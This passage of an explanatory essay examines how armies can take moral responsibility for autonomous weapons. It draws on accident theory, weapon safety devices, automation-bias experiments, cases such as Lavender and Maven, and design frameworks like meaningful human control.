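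Lovan's death is no evidence either way about other M18s. The US Army said in August 2026 that it had traced every alleged uncommanded discharge it had investigated to a trigger pull (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon dubs M18 handgun ‘safe and reliable’ after review*). The Air Force inspected 113,479 of its 117,864 M18s in use and rated 98.6 per cent satisfactory (Slayton, 2026, *Final Air Force review finds M18 pistols 'safe, reliable'*). The Department of the Air Force said that none showed a condition that could have made it fire by itself (*DAF releases final results of M18 MHS supplemental inspection*, 2026).

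Michigan Public described military records of nine unintended discharges between 2020 and 2023. In one, on Okinawa, investigators watched surveillance footage and concluded that a guard had not mishandled his pistol, which had fired with its safety on. The Marine Corps replied that experts had inspected the pistol and found it worked properly.

The FBI's ballistics laboratory examined another M18 pistol in 2024, after the Michigan State Police reported that it had fired in an officer's holster. TWZ's *Army’s Sig P320 Derived Pistols Will Remain Unchanged After Concerning FBI Report* (2025) explains that laboratory staff flexed the holstered pistol and then manually released the part that holds back the firing pin. In nine of about fifty attempts, the last internal safety did not stop the pin from firing a test cartridge.

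Those results have weaknesses. The testers had cut a window in the slide to watch a spring, and Sig Sauer objects that this removed part of the spring's support. The company says a later test, designed jointly with the FBI, produced no firings in 565 attempts. The laboratory concluded only that an uncommanded discharge might be possible if other parts failed first.

A trigger can also move without anyone meaning to fire. The FBI's testers found that a key could pull the trigger while the pistol was in its holster. If this happened to a soldier's pistol, the Army could truthfully attribute the shot to a trigger pull, even though nobody meant to fire. The military version has a manual safety that the police pistol lacked, and this should prevent most such accidents when it is on.

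The Army had handled an earlier defect well. In a drop test, the pistol's firing pin struck the cartridge hard enough to set it off, according to *XM17/XM18 MHS*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office. The Army made Sig Sauer change the trigger mechanism before any unit received the pistol, and the modified version passed. But the change may have caused two triggers to splinter in later trials.

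### Accidents with no single cause

A safety measure is another part that can break or interfere with the rest of the system. The sociologist Charles Perrow based his theory of accidents partly on this observation. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to correct one department's mistake.

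Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. Cooling water was escaping, but another instrument indicated too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. As UNIDIR notes, they also disbelieved some correct readings because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant worked.

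A system with only twenty parts has 190 pairs of parts and 1,140 groups of three. Engineers can test every part and perhaps every pair, but they will rarely test every group of three. Perrow called accidents caused by interactions between parts "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

An inquiry into an accident of this kind may find several small lapses, each forgivable. Perrow put the main responsibility on the people who decide to run such systems, and thought that humanity should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, an army that fields a complex, tightly coupled weapon can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted the particular accident, because it chose a weapon that would sooner or later have an accident of some kind.

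In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. Their software is complex, they may act faster than people can follow, and enemies will try to make them fail. He was especially concerned that an autonomous weapon may repeat an error until somebody regains control or it runs out of ammunition, whereas a person who approves each shot may notice the mistake and stop. If a robot attacks a wrong target every five minutes and its army takes an hour to notice, it makes twelve wrong attacks, and fifty robots with the same fault make 600.

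Scharre has also warned of a "flash war", similar to stock-market crashes in which trading programs react to one another within seconds. Two armies' weapons might set each other off in the same way, because neither side can test its software against the other's. Nobody can stop both sides on a battlefield the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

The argument applies much less to the munition in the bus case, which has one warhead and so can make only one mistaken attack. But the problem would return if an army launched 200 of them before anyone checked the results. An army can therefore limit the damage by restricting how many attacks its machines make before a person checks what they have hit.

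### Organisations that have few accidents

Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with surprisingly few accidents, including aircraft carrier crews. Jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, bombs and young sailors, many of whom leave after a year or two. The researchers found constant training, overlapping checks and a rule that even the most junior sailor on deck must halt flying if he sees something wrong.

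The US Navy's submarines provide further evidence. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost sixteen of them to causes other than combat. The last was the *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people on board. The navy then started SUBSAFE, a programme under which it checks and documents every part that keeps water out or lets a submarine surface. No submarine certified under the programme has sunk.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety*, and UNIDIR reproduces his comparison. The optimists think backup parts make a system safer and organisations learn from their mistakes. The pessimists think backups hide faults and encourage risk-taking, and that organisations often deny or misreport what went wrong. Lohatla supports the pessimists' view of learning, because news of a broken pin in one country apparently never reached another country that used the same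 gun.

SUBSAFE shows that careful organisations can make accidents much rarer, even if, as Perrow claims, they cannot eliminate them. If an army knows that certain habits prevent most accidents and neglects those habits, it is to blame for the accidents they would have prevented.

Those habits may be less effective with autonomous weapons. A carrier crew is safe largely because people notice trouble and stop, and UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among operators is enough when the machine works mostly on its own. Armies also have aims besides safety. A commander may order radio silence to surprise the enemy, and so give up the chance to stop a weapon that goes wrong. But people still test, load, update and launch these machines, and they can do so as carefully as a carrier crew.

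### Devices that keep a weapon under control

An interlock is a device that makes an action impossible until some condition holds. For example, a steel pin might keep the circuit between a munition's battery and its launch motor open until a soldier pulls the pin out. The army then knows that the munition cannot launch without a human act, even if its software fails completely.

Two interlocks are better than one if they fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 times, both fail together once in a million. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, both fail together about once in 20,000 times.

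People can remove that independence too. In 1967 an electrical surge fired a rocket from a parked jet on the carrier USS *Forrestal*, and the fire and explosions killed 134 sailors. Two safeguards should have prevented this. Crews were supposed to plug in a rocket's firing cable only at the catapult, just before take-off, and a safety pin was supposed to keep the firing circuit open until then. To save time, crews had begun plugging in the cables early and relying on the pins. Investigators concluded that the pin on the rocket that fired was also out.

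An arming sequence keeps a warhead harmless until it has been through the stages of a real launch. An artillery shell, for example, may arm only after the violent acceleration of firing and then rapid spin, which a fall from a truck will not produce. The American standard for fuzes with these sequences allows at most one failure in a million before anyone intentionally starts the sequence. The sequence gives the army control over where a warhead can explode, which protects its own troops and depots, and the villages along the supply route.

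Having several safety mechanisms is useful because some may fail. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to a 1969 memorandum by Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb gave no protection, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

Designers can limit where and when a weapon can do harm. In 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank the submarine, killing 78 of its crew. Many later torpedoes shut themselves down if they turn too far off course, whatever the cause. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires them to finish an attack within a set time and area. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

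Limits on time and area let a commander use what he knows about a place, such as when the bus passes. A time limit will not help if the munition misidentifies vehicles at other times of day, and a box on a map works only if the munition's position reading is correct. Because an enemy can jam or fake satellite signals, it is safer to back up the box with something simpler, such as a small fuel tank that limits the munition's range.

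An abort command lets the army stop a mistaken attack after launch, provided that somebody notices the mistake in time and the radio link works. The designers must also decide what the munition does if the link fails. If it continues, jamming removes the army's last chance to stop the attack. If it aborts and crashes in an empty field, an enemy can defeat every munition with a jammer. Many commanders will prefer the first option, and should then plan the attack as if there were no abort command.

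A self-destructing weapon blows itself up after a set time, while a self-deactivating one becomes harmless, for example when its battery runs down. With either kind, the army can tell people living nearby when the danger should be over, as long as the mechanism works.

### How often the devices fail

Landmines show why the failure rate of these devices matters. An ordinary mine may stay live for decades after soldiers lay it, and a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines still works after 120 days.

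If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain on the ground after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. That is a great improvement on 10,000 live mines, but a farmer can't tell the ten live ones from the 990 dead ones, so he can't safely plough his field until somebody has cleared them all.

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets that should explode on landing, and those that do not can kill people years later. The American M26 rocket carried 644 bomblets, and a launcher held twelve rockets, so a full salvo released 7,728. The US Army has reported a failure rate of 16 per cent for these bomblets, which would leave about 1,240 unexploded, compared with about 77 at a rate of 1 per cent.

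Engineers tried to solve the problem of unexploded bomblets with a self-destruct fuze. The Israeli M85 bomblet had one, and its makers claimed a failure rate of about 1 per cent. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, Norwegian researchers and clearance experts studied the sites where it had landed and put the rate at about 10 per cent. Tests on hard, open ground had not shown how the bomblet would behave in real conditions. An officer who trusted the makers' figure would have left behind about ten times as many unexploded bomblets as he expected.

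More than 100 states have joined a 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions. It exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to find a single target and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature.

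## Dividing decisions between operator and machine

An army that distrusts its software can forbid it to attack anything until an officer has approved the strike. In the bus case, the software would draw its red frame around the bus, and an officer would approve or reject the strike. If the passengers died, the army could at least name the person who had made the decision.

How much the officer's name on a decision means depends on what he could do before he answered. If he has ten seconds, he can read the label and glance at the picture, but he can't ask a neighbouring unit about the road or look up the bus timetable. The software also chooses what he sees, and its display may leave out morally important facts. If he has already approved sixty frames that morning and nobody has complained, he will probably approve the next one. If he hesitates, he has to weigh his own impression of a blurred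 shape against the output of a system that his superiors bought because they thought it was better at this than he is.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as the officer does when he approves the strike on the bus. In an error of omission, he fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm. Accurate machines can make these errors more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of them with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer whose software is wrong only twice a year may lose the habit of checking it.

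### How often people give way to a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right.

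People who knew least about AI changed their answer in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust the technology but not enough to see its limits. If they are right, a one-day course on AI could leave operators more trusting than no course would. But the researchers did not assign anyone to a course, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways besides that knowledge.

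These percentages understate how readily people yielded to the AI, because they include rounds in which it agreed with them. If it disagreed in half the rounds, and hardly anyone abandoned an answer it had confirmed, people yielded in roughly 32 to 50 per cent of disagreements. But yielding was not always a mistake. On average the participants had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

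Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task that people could do fairly well by themselves. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Each participant then saw eight grey pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture for enemies or for civilians. One picture came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree at random, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

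| | In the laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference to how often people gave way to it. In the online experiment, they gave way in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid that used gestures and facial expressions, and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that only displayed text.

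Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been good at the task. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time should usually defer to an independent adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, because when the two disagree the adviser has about a 78 per cent chance of being right. The online participants rated the robots as more capable than themselves, but they had no evidence for this and could not look at the symbol again. The officer in the bus case is in much the same position if he has neither an error rate for the software nor a clear view of the roof. Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers, and their task does not resemble real targeting, so the percentages may not apply to an army.

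Soldiers in training can be just as open to advice on a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed it again. The proportions were almost the same for both kinds of adviser, which suggests that cadets who defer to a machine may be inclined to defer to any adviser. But no group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, and some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

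Kahn and colleagues found more resistance. They gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people with some university education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, they estimated that cadets followed the AI 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. These estimates allow for skill at the task and background in AI. Good test results are a sound reason to listen to an adviser, and cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested.

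The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, but both figures are probably far too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which would give about 520 rounds with advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet whose correct answer the AI confirmed would apparently count as having rejected its advice.

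The cadets volunteered for a short survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and they took it three years after the public did. They were not under fire, and the test could not detect errors of omission. The study still suggests that people do not always defer as they did in the other experiments, but it cannot show whether the cadets' training made the difference.

### Feeling less responsible

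An officer can be responsible for a strike without feeling responsible, but the feeling matters because people who think a death will be their own doing are more likely to check again before acting. Psychologists measure this feeling by asking people either how responsible they feel or how much time seemed to pass between an action and its effect. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* explains that people perceive this interval as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when their hand moved involuntarily. A shorter perceived interval may reveal a sense of agency that people cannot easily report.

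People apparently find it hard to keep that sense of agency when somebody else carries out the action. *Only giving orders?* describes a pessimistic hypothesis that neither person feels agency, the one giving the order because he did not carry it out and the one following it because he did not choose it. An earlier experiment by Pfister and colleagues fitted this hypothesis, since neither leaders nor followers perceived a shortened interval before the final outcome. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports an experiment in which a computer replaced the human follower. People again had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of their commands.

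In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025), cadets playing drone operators decided whether to attack based on the enemies present and the risk to others. They worked with no AI, an aggressive AI or a conservative one. In morally difficult cases, the AI influenced their decisions and their implicit sense of agency rose. But they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Even a cautious AI adviser may therefore make officers feel less responsible for their decisions.

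The cadets may have been partly right, because the AI's designers also influenced the decision. However, the designers' share of responsibility need not reduce the officer's.

### Moral buffers and moral crumple zones

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, introduced the term "moral buffer" in 2004 for the distance that an interface puts between a person and the harm they do. One of her examples was a tool for planning missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. When the stranger was in another room, 65 per cent went up to the highest voltage, compared with 30 per cent when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

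Drone crews may show a similar effect. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites a US Air Force study in which 4 per cent of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with an estimated 12 to 17 per cent of veterans of close combat in Iraq or Afghanistan. But the veterans had also risked being killed, which would account for some of the difference. Distance also has advantages, since an officer who isn't afraid for his life may look at the evidence more carefully.

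A buffer can exist without physical distance. Filler describes confidence scores and validation procedures as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own. The label "94 per cent" could have this effect even on an officer standing beside the road.

A moral buffer makes a person feel less responsible than he is, but automation can also lead others to blame him too much. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame even though he had little control over the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it.

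Something close to this happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

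Vasquez was at fault, so she was not simply taking the blame for others. But Uber had relied on one person to do a dull job at which people are known to fail. An army would do the same if it made an operator watch farmland for forty minutes with a finger near the abort button. If he failed to notice the bus, investigators would see from the recording that he had plenty of time to press the button.

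### Lavender and Maven

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army often treated its output almost as an order. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics* quotes one officer as saying that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target". According to Abraham, officers used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. He also reported that the army used the software even though it had checked a sample and found errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

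If those numbers are right, the software marked about 3,700 people by mistake, and officers could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours of work. The review would have caught very few of the mistakes, however conscientious the officers were, because a civilian man whom the software had confused with a militant would pass a check on whether he was a man.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later report in *The Washington Post*, also think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

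That version moves the main decision up the chain of command. A commander who lowers the required score adds names to the list, and a larger share of them will probably be wrong. He may never see those names, but he is better placed than the analyst to answer for the error rate. Outsiders cannot tell which version is true without the army's records. One useful record would be how often analysts rejected a name. If a tenth of the names were wrong and analysts rejected only one name in 1,000, their review would have caught at most one mistake in a hundred.

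During the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used software called the Maven Smart System to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short period, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn and colleagues cite. Before the war, a unit using Maven had done with 20 people what took a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. If the smaller group handled the same number of targets, each person would account for a hundred times as many and could spend very little time on each one. Neither comparison measures how long an officer looked at a target before approving it, or how many targets were wrong.

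Ethics Unwrapped says some military leaders worry that soldiers may slip into "game ethics" because the screens look so much like gaming consoles. It adds that lawyers who think of a negotiation as a game behave less ethically than those who do not. Negotiating is very different from choosing targets, but the worry is the same as Cummings's about the cartoon dog.

### Arkin's responsibility advisor

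The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that a robot's software should make its users say that they are responsible. His design for an autonomous weapon includes an "ethical governor", which blocks any attack that would break the rules programmed into it, and a "responsibility advisor", which deals with the people in charge:

1. Before a mission, the advisor informs the operator and the commander of their responsibilities if they use the weapon in this particular situation.
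2. The weapon cannot use lethal force until they have explicitly accepted those responsibilities.
3. The advisor tells them about any change to the weapon's rules.
4. If the governor allows an attack, a human can still forbid it.
5. If the governor forbids an attack, two people must enter codes to override it, and they accept responsibility for doing so.

Arkin makes it much easier to prevent an attack than to force one. This is sensible because the army can often attack later but cannot undo a death. The procedure would also leave a record of who overrode which rule.

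There is some evidence that holding people accountable makes them more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and her colleagues told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation errors than the others. But they were students who expected to explain themselves to an experimenter, and ticking a box on a screen may not have the same effect on an officer who has done it every morning for a year. Doctors get used to warnings in a similar way. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, often because the alert was not useful.

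Accepting responsibility on a screen also gives an officer no more knowledge of the munition, or control over it, than he had before. If the manufacturer has hidden its test results, his acceptance has the same weakness as the moral gambit. The signed record could turn him into a moral crumple zone, since the army could produce it whenever someone asked who was at fault. A better form would require him to state how often the munition mistakes civilian vehicles for radar vehicles, and when somebody last checked whether buses use the road. If he could not answer, the munition would stay on the ground.

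Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the advisor. It showed that software can prompt people to accept responsibility, but it did not show that people who do so make fewer wrong strikes or can better explain them afterwards.

### The partnership architecture

Tjerk de Greef, who studies how people work with machines, and the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wanted operators to have the facts they need for a moral decision. In their partnership architecture, the human and the machine interpret the situation separately and at the same time. The software records its interpretation of every object, including those the operator isn't attending to, and the operator records his own. The system then compares the two. If the software has labelled a vehicle "radar vehicle" and the operator has labelled it "bus", the disagreement shows that one of them has missed something.

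The operator and machine divide the work according to explicit rules, set in advance, about what the machine may do by itself. De Greef and Leveringhaus call these rules working agreements. An officer might let the software identify objects with unmistakable characteristics and keep the ambiguous ones for himself. Under the agreement, he can delegate little at first and more as he learns what the software does well.

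Eight naval officers tried out the idea in a military simulation. They liked the division of labour, especially under time pressure, and were relieved that they could concentrate on the harder tasks. Some said they did not fully agree with the machine's interpretation but accepted, understood and respected it.

That last comment could be a sign of good teamwork or of automation bias. Telling which would require knowing whether the machine was right when the officers accepted its view. The trial showed that the officers found the arrangement agreeable, but not that they noticed more morally relevant facts or prevented more mistakes than officers with an ordinary display. Eight people would be too few to detect a moderate difference.

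Separate readings also do not prevent deference. Holbrook and colleagues and Horowitz and Kahn both had people give their own answer before they received any advice, and many then abandoned it. Suppose the software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for radar vehicles and the officer mistakes 5 per cent. If their errors are independent and a strike requires both to be wrong, they will attack 0.02 × 0.05, or one civilian vehicle in 1,000. If the officer instead gives way in 60 per cent of the cases where he correctly identified a civilian vehicle but the software disagreed, the rate rises to 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 1.24 per cent. That is about twelve times the rate without deference, compared with 2 per cent if the software decided alone.

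The architecture therefore needs a rule for when the officer and the software disagree. An army could treat the officer's first answer as final whenever he says that a vehicle is civilian, so that the software's answer could change his mind against a strike but never in favor of one. The army would miss some real radar vehicles this way. Where it cannot accept those misses, a second officer who has seen neither answer could look at the picture. The errors may still not be fully independent, because dust on the camera lens affects everyone who uses the picture.

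De Greef and Leveringhaus hold that operators will be responsible for the terms of their working agreements. This is reasonable if the operator chose the terms and understood them. But in many armies he would probably receive a standard agreement from headquarters, and he might only skim it. Whoever wrote the standard terms would then be mainly responsible for the division of work.

### Decisions recorded in advance

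Some weapons act too fast for an operator to follow, and others do so little for so long that nobody can stay alert. One person also cannot follow a swarm of hundreds of machines. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders make the important decisions beforehand, when they have time to think, and record them in an "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they want in case they later become unable to decide.

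Before writing a directive, the commander and the experts advising him would get to know the system through trials, exercises and simulations. Engineers could slow down a simulated cyber defence system enough for people to examine each decision, or condense weeks of an underwater drone's simulated voyage into the moments when something happened. The directive would then set out what the system may do. After a wrong strike, investigators could compare the directive with what the system did.

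In the bus case, a directive might forbid attacks within 200 metres of the road before nine in the morning, or allow the munition to attack only stationary vehicles. The second rule could have saved a moving bus even if nobody had known about the software's trouble with luggage. The families could also ask why the commander had thought such a rule was enough, or why he had left it out.

The medical comparison is imperfect because a patient who writes a directive accepts risks to her own body, while a commander accepts them for bus passengers who have not been asked. Directives do not always work well in hospitals either. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that living wills had largely failed, partly because people cannot predict what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced, and partly because the document is often vague or missing when doctors need it. A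 commander would have similar trouble foreseeing a battle, and the enemy would try to create situations that the commander's directive did not cover.

Devitt says that she proposes only a method, and does not specify the legal and ethical requirements, operational limits or risk assessment that a particular weapon would need. A later paper with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), likewise favours a command model, in which people delegate authority for decisions on the spot. It acknowledges a "fundamental tension" between using the speed of AI and keeping human control within the decision cycle. Directives ease that tension by having people decide earlier, but only for events that somebody foresaw. For anything else, the directive needs a default, and the safest for the people on the ground is for the munition not to attack.

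## Turning responsibility into design requirements

A commander can forbid attacks on moving vehicles only if the munition can detect whether a vehicle is moving. Engineers decide years before launch whether it will have that ability, often with cost, weight and range in mind. If the army wants to be able to take responsibility for its munition, somebody has to specify requirements that engineers can meet and testers can check. "Operators must understand the system" is too vague, because two honest testers could disagree about whether the munition meets it.

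### Three kinds of investigation

Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed in the 1990s, turns values into specifications through three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. Friedman distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. In the bus case, the operator is a direct stakeholder and the passengers are indirect. In an empirical investigation, researchers use interviews, surveys and experiments to find out what stakeholders care about and how they behave with the technology. In a technical investigation, engineers examine which features of the machine help or hinder a value, and try to design better ones.

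Mary Cummings, who introduced the term "moral buffer", applied the method in 2006 to the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. In the conceptual part, she treated human welfare as a fundamental value for engineers and added the legal principles of proportionality and of distinguishing soldiers from civilians. In a related experiment, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles at once. With 16, their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse. An engineer can turn this result directly into a limit on missiles per operator, which nobody could have worked out by thinking about human welfare.

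Designers can begin with any of the three and usually return to each. If operators in a trial can recite how the software works but still launch it in the wrong conditions, the designers have to reconsider what they meant by "understand".

### What defence staff and civilians said

In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum asked two groups of people about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul in Iraq. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed. The driver is a known insurgent, and the four people inside have objects shaped like weapons. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children playing near the road. Each participant read one of three versions: a human operated the drone, the drone was autonomous, or the drone was autonomous and weighed the pros and cons before deciding to attack.

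The first group had 239 people who worked for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military and 90 civilian. The second had 294 civilians the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated nine statements from 0 to 100, such as "The actions of the drone respect human dignity."

| | Defence staff | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
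| Respect for human dignity | Higher for the human-operated drone | No difference |
| Trust | Higher for the human-operated drone | No difference |
| Worry | Higher for the autonomous drone | Higher for the autonomous drone |
| Support for military use | Higher for the human-operated drone | Higher for the human-operated drone |
| Blame placed on the drone | Higher for the human-operated drone | Higher for the autonomous drone |

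Ratings for harm and fairness hardly differed between the drones in either group. Every drone scored poorly on dignity, averaging below 40 in both groups, so a remote pilot did not remove the participants' misgivings about killing by drone.

Verdiesen and colleagues were surprised that defence staff placed more blame on the human-operated drone. Participants rated the statement "The drone is to blame for the action", and people who work with drones may have taken "the drone" to include its pilot. If so, their answers made sense as a judgement about the pilot, and the two groups were answering different questions.

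The researchers call the study exploratory. Neither of their samples was representative, they had not tested their questions beforehand, and they decided afterwards that anxiety is an emotion rather than a moral value. They also note that the study reflects a Western view. As far as anyone knows, none of the participants had to live under drones, although such people are stakeholders under Friedman's method.

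Even a perfect survey would not settle the moral question. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that Value Sensitive Design lacks an ethical theory for deciding which of people's values deserve weight. If most people worried about a weapon that spared more civilians, their worry would be a reason to explain the weapon better, but not obviously a reason to use one that killed more civilians. The survey is more useful for warning designers about what they might otherwise leave out, since an engineer asked for a "responsible" munition would think of error rates long before dignity.

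### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons, without agreeing on what it is. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
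- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person to account for those effects.

Being in a position to understand these things is enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Philosophers use the word "tracing" when they trace a drunk driver's crash back to his drinking, but here it means a condition that a design can fail to meet before anyone has been hurt.

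Engineers can test tracking with pairs of pictures. Suppose they start with 500 pictures of buses and make a copy of each with luggage added to the roof. The passengers are the reason not to attack, and the luggage does not affect that reason, so no label should change. If the software relabels 40 of the buses as "radar vehicles", it has failed in 8 per cent of the pairs. The engineers must also replace the buses in the pictures with radar vehicles and check that the labels do change, because software that labelled everything a bus would pass the luggage test.

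The munition cannot respond to some reasons. It may correctly identify a radar vehicle but not detect the ambulance parked beside it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole system, including people, so the army could still meet it if the operator saw the ambulance and aborted the attack. Testing this requires an exercise in which the ambulance arrives after the launch and someone counts how often the attack still goes ahead.

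The condition also depends on whose reasons are relevant. A munition that carried out the wishes of a commander who wanted to kill bus passengers would respond very well to his reasons. The designers therefore have to decide in their conceptual investigation that the law and the passengers' lives count for more than what the operator wants.

To test tracing, the army can name an officer before the launch and ask her how often, and in what conditions, the munition errs over this kind of land. It can also check whether she knows that the families' questions would come to her. A harder test is a staged inquiry, in which the army plants a fault in a simulated mission, gives the records to officers who don't know what the fault is, and sees whether they can find it.

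Together the two conditions make it possible to check whether an army is "in a position to take moral responsibility", a phrase that Harbers and colleagues leave undefined. Tracking roughly corresponds to the control condition and tracing to the knowledge condition. For the army's purposes, however, tracing should require that the person who understands the munition be in the army. If the manufacturer hid its test results, its own engineer understood the munition and could be held to account, so the condition as stated is met even though nobody in the army could have explained the strike on the bus. The condition is also met if the results were on file but unread, because the commander was in a position to understand them. That is right for assigning blame, but it does not prevent the passengers' deaths, so a designer should require actual understanding before the launch.

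### A specification for the munition

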